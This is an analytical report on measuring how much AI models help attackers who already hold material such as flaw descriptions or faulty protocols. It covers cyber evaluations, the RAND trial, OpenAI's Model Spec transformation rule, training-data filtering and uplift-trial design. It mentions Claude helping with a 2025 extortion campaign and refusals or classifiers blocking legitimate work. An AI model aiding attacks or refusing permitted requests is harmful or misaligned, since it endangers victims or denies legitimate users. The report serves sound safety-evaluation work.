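A description of a flaw can't increase a model's chance of success if the model would succeed without it. This was the case for two models tested on Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network had no deliberately planted way in, so the models had to find a route themselves (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

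A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and nobody was defending the network. An attacker may already have initial access, for example through a stolen password. The result is therefore strong evidence that these models don't need a description of a flaw, but weaker evidence that they could break into such a network from outside.

A description of a flaw could still save time and money. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That expense is trivial for an attacker with one target, but attacking 1,000 similar networks would cost $168,000. A description of a flaw they all shared could save much of that money, which would be throughput uplift.

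The evidence is less clear for better-protected targets. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's own experts had more success. They asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without hints about where to look. In each case it found unknown flaws and produced a working exploit. Astra took 29 hours to exploit a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 to exploit the official release.

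Astra had no description of a flaw, but it did have the source code for both targets, which was useful. It could also use up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a task), which may partly explain why it did better than in Irregular's tests.

A description should help most on targets where models can exploit a flaw but rarely find one (high e, low f). If models can't exploit the flaw even with a description, they need a different kind of help. ExploitGym suggests this is still common, since Astra fails more than half the challenges despite having a description and an input that triggers the flaw. A nearly finished exploit might help more, just as four finished steps helped Ben more than one did in the five-step example.

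None of these tests directly measures Ben's uplift, because they compare a model with information to a model without it. Suppose that without a model Ana has a 1% chance of success and Ben has 20%, and that a strong model raises these to 90% and 95%. The description adds 19 points without the model and only 5 with it, so Ben loses most of his advantage over Ana. But the model still raises Ben's chance by 75 points, compared with 89 for Ana. The 14-point difference between their gains equals the drop in what the description adds.

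If an evaluator finds that a description of a flaw no longer helps a model, the model may still help people who hold such descriptions, because it may now help everyone. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 920 real flaws that covers finding, triggering and patching them. A test like this can show which of these stages a model still needs help with, and therefore which kinds of material are still useful to an attacker.

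Defenders can use the same abilities. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and that Mozilla released fixes. If an attacker already knew about one of these flaws, the fix makes that knowledge less useful, at least against people who update their browsers.

### People attacking with and without a model

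*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a RAND trial that compared people with and without AI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave cybersecurity challenges to 157 people of different skill levels. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack.

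Access to AI generally made no statistically significant difference to the share of people who completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI, so there were few completions to compare, as was also the case in Active Site's laboratory trial. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 percentage points for people with technical backgrounds.

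The trial was too small to settle the matter. Even a single comparison of all 157 people, with about half succeeding, would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference was at least about 22 percentage points. Splitting people by skill makes real effects even easier to miss. An uplift of 18 points would be important if real, but it could be due to chance.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Someone who already has a description of a flaw, or part of an exploit, may be past that stage. If so, the models of 2025 might have helped Ben less than they helped Ana, which fits the view that a model and the material an attacker already holds are substitutes for each other.

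That pattern may not last. The CyberGym scores of GPT-5 and its successors suggest that models have since improved greatly at the later stages. Attackers can also hand much more of the work to a current model, whereas people in the trial were trying to carry out attacks themselves with a model's help.

AI may also have saved time. Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures could understate the benefit, because if AI enabled some slower people to finish instead of giving up, they would lower the AI group's average speed.

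Refusals probably reduced the uplift too. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Attackers who run a model without such safeguards wouldn't face this delay.

The trial didn't measure how much a model helps people repair a faulty exploit or old malicious code, because it didn't give them any to fix. Such help could matter to criminals, because a program that worked last year may fail after its target changes, and the person who bought or copied it may not know how to update it. The extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 doesn't isolate the effect of repair either, because Claude helped with so many parts of it. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security teams build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. If the database recorded what each attacker already had,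 it could help distinguish repairing old code from writing new code.

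## How do AI developers treat harmful material that users supply?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, allows a model to translate a dangerous document that a user supplies, which adds no new information. It forbids the model from correcting the document's mistakes, because that would give the user information the document didn't contain.

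### OpenAI's rule on transforming content

Under the October 2025 version, a model should comply with "limited requests" to transform or analyse restricted or sensitive content that the user directly provided. Restricted content includes dangerous technical information and private personal data, and sensitive content includes erotica and gore. The model may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or format the text, or improve its grammar.

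The permitted tasks all convert the user's material without adding content. The model must not "create or infer missing parts" of disallowed content, which rules out completion. It also must not clarify or correct instructions intended for harmful or illicit activities, and a neighbouring rule forbids it to improve a user's plans for illicit behaviour. The exception covers only material that the user includes directly, so a link or a title isn't enough.

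Neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the rule. The rule doesn't cover sexual content involving minors, which a model must not transform at all. The ban on completing and correcting applies only to disallowed material, so a model may fill the gaps in a Greek inscription or fix a bread recipe.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives two examples of how the model should handle material that users supply. In one, a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German, and the model should translate it. In the other, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and wants a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the spreadsheet, although the Spec's privacy rule would have it decline to look up a private person's phone number for a user who had only the name.

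OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* cover the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do. OpenAI announced a larger reorganisation on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The release notes for the three revisions don't mention the transformation rule, but they also don't list every small edit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found the two similar in practice. So the rule has probably survived, perhaps in different words.

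The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave. The company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Is converting a document harmless if the user already has it?

OpenAI argues that transforming content that a user supplies adds little risk, because the user already has the content and many tools without advanced AI can encode, format, spell-check or translate it.

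The uplift is small because another tool could do the same job. Ben already having the document doesn't by itself make the uplift small, because his baseline includes it.

Suppose Ben has a plan for a crime, written in a language he can't read, and would have a 30% chance of success if he could read it. Free translation software gets most of it right and gives him a 27% chance, so a perfect translation from a model adds only 3 percentage points. Now suppose the plan is a photo of difficult handwriting in a language the software doesn't support. Without the model his chance is close to zero, so the model adds nearly 30 points. He could hire a human translator, but the translator may report the plan.

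The argument works well for the question about cannabis, which any translation app can handle. It also works for most alumni directories. Copying 5,000 entries by hand at 20 seconds each would take about 28 hours, but ordinary software can extract a neatly laid out table in minutes. The argument is weaker for a directory of crooked scans with a different layout on each page, because the model might save someone most of those 28 hours.

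The argument is weaker for large collections. The rule permits summarising and classifying, but OpenAI's examples of what simpler tools can do include neither. Classifying would save the thief with 200,000 stolen files a lot of time, and keyword search can do only part of that work.

OpenAI may have intended "limited" to exclude a job of that size, but the rule doesn't set a number. Under the rule, the model should also assume that users have the right to share what they upload, because OpenAI's terms of service require them to have it. A thief who uploads stolen material breaks those terms, but the model usually can't tell. OpenAI acknowledges that a model often lacks the context to judge misuse, and says it may block specific requests, monitor for unusual activity or respond to reports.

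Monitoring accounts works better against high-volume misuse than applying a rule to each request. A request to summarise one contract looks the same whether it comes from a thief or a lawyer, but an account that processes thousands of internal files from unrelated companies looks unusual. Monitoring can't detect a thief who runs an open model at home.

Another good argument for the exception doesn't depend on the uplift being small. Lawyers, journalists and auditors summarise confidential documents every day, and OpenAI cites content moderation and annotation as legitimate uses. A ban on converting such material would stop far more legitimate users than thieves.

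### Where conversion turns into something else

The rule depends on whether the model adds content, not on how much the user gains. The table gives cases where the user gains little and cases where the user could gain a lot.

| Kind of help | October 2025 rule | Small uplift | Possibly large uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Allowed | A short text in a language that free software handles | A huge archive of stolen files |
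| Completion | Forbidden for disallowed content | A missing word that the context makes obvious | A missing step that only specialists know |
| Correction | Forbidden for harmful instructions | A spelling mistake | A fault that a novice can't find |
| Restoration | Not named | Blur that ordinary photo software removes | A number plate too squashed for a person to read |

A rule based on added content is easier to apply than one based on uplift, because the model can compare its output with the user's input but has little information about the user's skills or other tools. The forbidden kinds of help are also those for which expertise matters most. Current models correctly answer nearly half of the questions on tests of faulty laboratory protocols, so a model that freely corrected dangerous protocols could be a real help to a novice.

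Restoration is hard to classify because straightening a photo of a squashed number plate resembles conversion, while sharpening a badly blurred one can amount to inferring missing parts.

Translation can also correct errors in the source text. A technical translator who finds an impossible quantity in a recipe may assume it's a typo and correct it. A language model may do this without being asked, because it has learned what such texts usually contain. Under OpenAI's rule, a translation of harmful instructions should therefore keep their mistakes.

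That requirement is in tension with the October 2026 revision. Constantin reports that the new Spec is meant to make the model understand what people want instead of following instructions literally. Most people who ask for a translation of a faulty manual would want to know about the fault, but if the manual is dangerous, it is safer for the model to do only what the user asked.

The ban on correction also depends on purpose, since it covers instructions "intended" for harm. A vaccine researcher and an attacker might submit the same faulty protocol. The Spec has no "good cause" exception that would let the researcher get new restricted information by explaining why they need it, presumably because an attacker could give the same explanation.

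### Does it help if the model never learned the subject?

Rules and monitoring offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then modify the model and run it in private. A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training language models of the same design from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. Each model was trained on the same amount of text, about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

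The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main training set and 9% in a smaller set used at the end of training. A milder version had a second AI model check the flagged documents in the smaller set and keep the harmless ones, so it removed only 5% of that set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

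To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues started with a public test of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the full test right, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%, so a raw score on that test is a poor measure of knowledge. They made two harder versions, one with 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, and one with 1,076 questions for which the model never saw the options side by side.

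The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without visible options. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful topics. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

The filtered models also withstood attempts to teach them the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. This is good evidence that filtering is hard to undo, though only for small models. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers), about 1/400 of the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A much larger model might infer some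 of the missing facts from the biology that remained in its training data.

The filtered models did well, however, when the user supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and tested the models with and without that summary in the prompt. Models that had also undergone circuit breaking mostly failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. No defence in the study withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

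A filtered model can therefore still help someone who has a complete document, but this test doesn't show that it helps much. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary, so a person could have answered them without AI. They similarly argue that models with web search probably add little if the user could run the same search. Like OpenAI's argument about translation, their reasoning is convincing for one short English text but less so for a whole archive.

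The study also didn't test correction. To find the fault in a bad protocol, a model needs some knowledge of what a good one looks like, which is the kind of knowledge the filter removes. A filtered model might summarise Ben's protocol perfectly without detecting the fault. If so, filtering would protect best against completion and correction, and least against conversion. OpenAI makes a similar distinction, but a filtered model wouldn't have to judge the user's intentions.

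The researchers also tried teaching models false biology by training them on rewritten versions of the relevant papers. A model that had learned the false version might "correct" a dangerous protocol into a less effective one, leaving an attacker worse off than without the model. Training on the false papers gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject.

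### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of a model close to the frontier before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%.

The model's failure rate on the tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the finished model kept 48 of the 57.5 percentage points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor, or 83%. Someone who switched from the old model to the new one would still get far more help with hacking.

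The removal may have had a limited effect because it came late. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot filtered only that later training, the new model started with everything the base model had already learned about attacks. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the beginning of training.

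How well a developer can keep harmful capabilities out of a model also depends on the subject. An obscure fact about a virus appears in few papers, and a model that isn't trained on them may never learn it. But writing an exploit relies heavily on ordinary programming and debugging skills, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for its intended customers.

Neither score measures how the change affected someone with an unfinished exploit. Such a user supplies some of the missing knowledge, so the removal might hinder them less than it hinders someone starting from nothing. But it might hinder them more if the model mainly lost the ability to finish exploits. Moonshot could find out by varying how much information the test gives the model, as CyberGym does.

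Maier calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch. By August 2025, several large developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had said that they filtered harmful text from training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### What strictness costs legitimate users

Defenders, moderators and scientists also bring harmful material to models, and they need different kinds of help. A security team trying to learn what an unfamiliar program on its network does, or a moderator sorting thousands of posts, mostly needs conversion, which OpenAI's rule allows. A scientist whose virus won't grow needs correction, so a ban on correcting dangerous material is hardest on researchers who work with such material for good reasons.

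Anthropic's biology filter works by subject. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Claude Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check for protected topics and harmful outputs, and pass blocked requests to Opus 5, a less capable model that may still answer them.

The classifier also caught people asking about their own medical test results. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, cutting biology-related fallbacks to Opus 5 by about 85%. Patients, students and doctors should now reach Fable 5 much more often. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so by Anthropic's account Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

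If someone uploads a virology protocol, OpenAI's rule would allow a model to translate it but not to make a harmful correction, whereas Anthropic's filter may send both requests to the weaker model. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's rule describes how a model should behave, while Anthropic's filter is a separate system around a model. OpenAI also uses safeguards outside the model. A filter based on subject is simpler because it doesn't need to distinguish translation from correction, but it blocks more harmless requests.

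Anthropic says it used a broad filter because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also argues that useful research in this subject is hard to separate from dangerous research. For example, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

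Even an accurate filter will mostly stop innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose ten in 10,000 biology requests are dangerous, and a filter catches nine of them but also blocks 5% of the harmless requests, or about 500. Reducing those wrongly blocked requests by 85% would leave 75, about eight for every dangerous request caught. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm the nine would have done and on what the filter delays. Delaying a student's homework by a few days is a minor harm compared with a biological attack, but delaying vaccine research could itself lead to deaths.

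The reported 85% figure for fallbacks doesn't measure whether the new classifier is also easier for attackers to get past. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but this is much less precise than the 85% figure.

Refusals also hinder legitimate cybersecurity work. They were common in the RAND trial, although all participants had permission to attack the practice targets. A security team responding to a real attack has less time to rephrase a refused question.

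Developers increasingly respond by checking who the user is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists similar arrangements at OpenAI, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a biology model for approved customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of models trained on filtered data keep dangerous knowledge in a separate database, which the model can access only when serving trusted users.

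OpenAI also offers approved organisations a classifier for images of child sexual abuse, the one kind of material that its ordinary models must not transform for anyone. Its scores help trained reviewers decide what to look at first, and the organisation remains responsible for the decision. The classifier helps moderators without creating a general exception that an abuser could also use.

When developers check users, they rely on evidence of who someone is and where they work instead of guessing the person's intentions. This suits universities and drug companies, which can apply for approval in advance. An independent researcher may not qualify, and a small hospital that finds malicious code on its computers can't wait for approval if it hasn't already applied.

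## How should uplift from improving held material be measured?

OpenAI's rules treat material that a user supplies as a special case, but trials of how much AI helps people rarely do. Most trials give all participants the same goal and let only some of them use a model, which measures the uplift for someone who starts with nothing. To measure the uplift for someone who already has material to improve, a trial also needs to give all participants the same material.

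### A trial with four groups

Suppose researchers choose a harmless laboratory task and randomly assign people to four groups, or arms. Two groups get a nearly correct protocol, and two get only the goal. One group of each kind can also use an AI model. Everyone has the best ordinary tools, such as search engines and standard software. The success rates in this example are invented.

| | Ordinary tools only | Tools and a model | What the model adds |
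|---|---|---|---|
| No material (Ana) | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Material (Ben) | 20% | 45% | 25 points |
| What the material adds | 15 points | 38 points | |

The difference between the two uplifts, which statisticians call the interaction, is 25 − 2 = 23 points. Reading down the table gives the same number, because the material adds 15 points without a model and 38 with one. A positive interaction means the model and the material are complements, and a negative one means they are substitutes.

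If the trial left out the group that has material but no model, an evaluator might compare Ben's 45% with Ana's 5% and credit the model with 40 points instead of 25. If it left out both groups that have material, it would show only Ana's 2 points.

The researchers also need to assign the material at random. People who already hold a nearly working protocol are often more skilled, so comparing them with everyone else would mix the effect of the material with the effect of skill.

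If 1% of attackers hold such material and get an uplift of 25 points, while the rest get 2, the average uplift is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 25 = 2.23 points, which almost completely hides the holders' larger uplift.

The size of an interaction depends on whether success rates are compared by difference or by ratio. With help on a single step, the five-step example had an interaction of nearly 30 percentage points but none in ratios. The preferred main measure in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* is the ratio. If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, and the paper treats this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. In a small trial, the lack of successes without the model may just be chance. If the true success rate without the model is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 people will succeed.

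### How many people would it take?

The table shows how many people each arm would need in the invented example. The third column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The last column gives the number needed for a 95% confidence interval that extends 5 points either side of the estimate.

| Quantity | True value | People per arm to detect it | People per arm to estimate it within 5 points |
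|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's uplift (5% to 7%) | 2 points | About 2,200 | About 170 |
| Ben's uplift (20% to 45%) | 25 points | About 54 | About 630 |
| Interaction | 23 points | About 78 | About 800 |

Ana's uplift is 12.5 times smaller than Ben's. The number of people needed rises with the square of that ratio, which alone would require about 156 times as many people. But success rates near zero vary less by chance, which reduces the multiplier to about 41.

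Estimating the interaction to a given precision takes more people than estimating either uplift, because chance affects the results of all four groups. With n people in each arm, its standard error is:

√[(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.55) / n]

With 78 people per arm, that is about 8 points. The interaction (23 points) still takes far fewer people to detect than Ana's uplift (2 points) because it is much larger.

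Most interactions will be smaller. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that testing an interaction takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect, such as the model's average effect on everyone in the trial. That rule assumes the two effects are the same size. If the interaction in the example were half as large, detecting it would take roughly 310 people per arm, or more than 1,200 in total.

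Few trials are that big. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies about 16 of those studies. The median study had 110 participants. A two-arm trial of that size could just about detect Ben's uplift if every participant had the material. Split into four arms, it would have only a 39% chance of detecting the interaction.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends testing the interaction directly. If researchers instead test the two uplifts separately and find that Ben's is statistically significant and Ana's isn't, they can't conclude that material makes the difference, since Ana's result may be insignificant only because it is imprecise.

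Researchers also disagree about how strict the test should be. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, which guards against false alarms. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends at least 95% power at the usual 5% level, because overlooking a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. For Ben's uplift, either rule raises the sample needed per arm from 54 to about 90, and following both raises it to about 135. Missing a 25-point uplift seems worse than investigating one that doesn't exist, so if researchers can follow only one rule, the extra power is the better choice.

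A non-significant result doesn't show that a model is safe. With 78 people per arm, an estimated uplift of 2 points for Ana would have a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 9. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an uplift would matter and then check whether the data rule out an uplift that large. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers report which effects a study had enough power to detect.

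### A study with three of the four groups

Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights have come close to the four-arm design. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, distinguish generative uplift, where a model helps someone create a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps them improve an existing plan. Of the ten earlier studies they list on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, two partly separate these kinds of uplift and the other eight do not separate them.

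In one study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional CBRN attacks. One group wrote plans without a model in a six-hour session, then revised them with a model in a four-hour session. A second group wrote plans without a model and didn't return for a second session, and a third used a model from the start. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved a model, and nobody carried out any of the plans.

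The model provided what the study calls material uplift only for radiological plans. For chemical plans, it improved revisions on operational measures, such as avoiding detection, but made no difference to their scientific quality. In at least one of the four fields, the generative and revisionist results were both statistically significant but in opposite directions, which is good evidence that a test of one kind of help can't replace a test of the other. The study tested a version of the model that Amazon had not yet released. Amazon reports that the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds after the company added safeguards.

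Gupta and colleagues did not include a group that revised its plans without a model. That comparison is needed because a second session gives anyone time to notice mistakes. Suppose a plan scores 40 out of 100 after the first session and 50 after a second session with a model. If a second session without a model would have raised the score to 46, the model added 4 points, not 10. Gupta and colleagues could have made this comparison by inviting the second group back to revise its plans with ordinary tools.

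The study's rule for declaring material uplift also suits Ana better than Ben. A measure must improve by at least 10% of its range, and by a statistically significant amount, for both new and revised plans. Requiring both reduces the risk of mistaking noise for uplift. But the invented trial would fail because Ana gains only 2 points, even though Ben gains 25. Judging the two kinds of help separately would avoid this problem.

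The participants revised plans they had written themselves, so they knew what they had meant, but their lack of expertise limited the quality of their drafts. Someone who steals an expert's protocol may have a better document but understand it less, so the study can't show how much a model would help that person.

### How complete and how correct should the material be?

Testing only one version of the material can give a misleading result, because the model may be unable to finish a version that lacks too much and can add nothing to one that is already complete.

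As an example, suppose each missing step in the five-step task has a 0.3 chance of success without a model, and any steps the person already holds are finished and correct. The table gives the uplift in percentage points when a model raises that chance to 0.6 or to 0.95 for every missing step.

| Steps missing | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at 0.6 | 0 | 30 | 27 | 19 | 12 | 8 |
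| Model at 0.95 | 0 | 65 | 81 | 83 | 81 | 77 |

The weaker model adds the most uplift when one step is missing, while the stronger model adds the most when three are missing. An evaluator who always removed one step would measure the stronger model's uplift as 65 points and miss the 83-point uplift it provides when three are missing. Evaluators should therefore test several levels of completeness, as CyberGym does with information about software flaws, and repeat the tests as models improve.

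Correctness needs a separate test that keeps the amount of material fixed and varies the number of planted errors. Some versions should have no errors, because a model can also damage correct material. Suppose a protocol has 20 steps, one of them faulty. A model fixes the faulty step 80% of the time but wrongly changes each correct step 5% of the time, and any wrong change ruins the experiment. The chance of a working protocol is 0.8 × 0.95¹⁹, or 30%. Reducing the rate of wrong changes to 1% raises it to 66%.

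The first model would have a 64% chance of ruining a perfect 20-step protocol if asked to check it. A test that only counts how often a model finds the planted error would score both models at 80%.

### Whose skill should the test represent?

Gupta and colleagues admitted people with a little relevant education and excluded those with more. One of their reasons is that experts' existing ability would inflate the measured effect. That isn't convincing for a trial with a control group, since equally skilled people without the model would show how much existing ability contributes. Their better reason is that most developers' safety policies focus on whether a model enables people to pose a serious threat when they otherwise couldn't.

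The uplift from improving held material can depend on the holder's skill, so a study that tests only one skill level can leave out people who matter. A biologist with a failed protocol may need only one correction, which a novice with the same protocol may not understand. Skill probably matters much less when the material is a blurred photo. Researchers can recruit people at several skill levels and randomise separately within each level, so that every arm of the study has a similar mix of skills.

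Evaluators also need to consider people's skill with AI. Paskov and colleagues report an expert's view that a complete novice with AI may show little uplift now but more after six months of practice. A trial can therefore underestimate what the same model will add a year later.

Testing each person both with and without the model can reduce the number of participants a study needs, because differences between people affect the comparison less. But people can't forget what a model has taught them, so those who use it for the first task may do better on the second than they otherwise would. Researchers should give each person a different task each time and randomise the order.

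### Choosing an outcome

The right outcome depends on what the attacker wants from the material.

| Held material | Harmless stand-in | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred number plate | A plate made up for the test | Whether the list of candidates includes the right one | A sharp picture |
| Poor recording | Actors reading an invented conversation | Whether names, times and places are right | Pleasant sound |
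| Redacted document | A document about invented people | How many names are right and how many wrong | A fluent sentence |
| Faulty protocol | A protocol for a harmless experiment | Whether the experiment works | Expert-sounding advice |
| Description of a software flaw | A practice program with a planted flaw | Whether the exploit works | Plausible code |
| Someone's photo | A consenting adult's photo with a harmless edit | Whether people who know the person recognise them | How accurate the invented parts are |

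Restored evidence can be judged by how closely it matches the original, and a protocol by whether it works. An edited photo is harder to assess because what matters is the harm to the person in it. Researchers shouldn't create abusive pictures to measure that harm, but they can test whether the model preserves a person's likeness in a harmless edit and, separately, whether it refuses abusive requests. Neither test measures the victim's distress or how widely a picture would spread, so evidence about those has to come from real cases.

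A convincing output is a poor measure of uplift for most of these materials. Gupta and colleagues asked experts to rate plans written or revised with a model, and 69% of the chemical plans were rated expert level or above. Yet the model gave no material uplift for chemical plans, and technical experts estimated that these plans had, on average, only an 11% chance of getting as far as releasing the chemical. The study reports expert-level ratings only for plans that involved a model, so there is no baseline to compare them with. The study also checked people's conversations with the model for scientific and instructional keywords. At least 96% passed in every field, so this check couldn't distinguish fields where the model helped from fields where it didn't.

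Hiding which plans involved a model only partly solves this, because graders may still reward good prose. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or long-winded text. Gupta and colleagues told their experts not to penalise plans for using brief bullet points. A stronger check is to test the result, as the number-plate study did by comparing each restored plate with the true one.

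When an attacker aims to deceive, as with a cloned voice, the right outcome to measure is how convincing the material is. Even then, researchers should measure what the audience does, since a better-written phishing message may not deceive more people.

### Confidence, time and cost

Two models can be right equally often and still differ in how useful they are. Suppose each gives the correct fix half the time. Model A assigns 90% confidence to its correct fixes and 10% to its wrong ones, while Model B assigns 90% to all of them. An attacker using Model A can skip the low-confidence fixes, but one using Model B has to try each fix to find out whether it works.

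The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, with a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.01 and Model B scores 0.41. A model that always said 50% would score 0.25, so Model B's stated confidence is less useful than no stated confidence. Researchers should also ask participants how sure they are before telling them the result, because a model may leave people confident in a wrong answer.

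When people can retry, researchers also need to measure how long they take. Averaging the times of only those who finish can mislead, as with the RAND cybersecurity trial. Hong and colleagues avoided this in the Active Site laboratory trial by plotting the share of each whole group that had succeeded by each day, including people who never finished.

Cost per success combines the success rate with the price of trying. Suppose each attempt costs $100 without a model and $110 with one. Dividing by the success rates in the four-arm example gives:

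| | Without a model | With a model | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $2,000 | $1,571 | 21% |
| Ben | $500 | $244 | 51% |

These figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend including economic measures in cyber evaluations, because lower costs are one of the main reasons criminals adopt a new tool. A model that halves what Ben spends could matter even if he would eventually have succeeded without it.

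### What official and industry guidance covers

Existing guidance on uplift studies covers the baseline tools in more detail than the material participants already hold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes comparing novices who have AI with a control group that uses standard online resources. It recommends enough participants, random assignment and safe substitutes for harmful tasks, but doesn't specify what material participants should already hold.

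A RAND-led study by Paskov and colleagues found that some control groups had only basic internet search, while others had human experts or other software. Their interviewees recommended stating the choice of control group clearly and matching it to the decision each study is meant to inform. That advice extends easily to held material, but their discussion of control groups is about which tools participants can use.

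In a RAND trial commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, Aguirre and colleagues compared people by skill and access to AI. They recommend standardising tests of uplift for cyberattacks, and such a standard could include the material each participant starts with.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a 2026 draft by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The draft covers automated tests of models, not trials with people. In a separate list of open questions about measurement, NIST notes that many evaluations lack relevant baselines.

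An earlier draft, announced in January 2025 in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, deals directly with misuse. According to Gupta and colleagues, NIST argues in its guidance on this subject that evaluations should mimic the situations in which people are expected to use a model. By this principle, if some attackers will bring a faulty protocol, a test should supply one.

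### Could the tests themselves be dangerous?

If participants in a test correct a dangerous protocol that didn't work, the researchers have created a hazard and may have shown the participants how to repeat the correction. Publishing the results can also do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reports on biological evaluations could increase the risks they are meant to help people understand, and proposes three tiers of disclosure.

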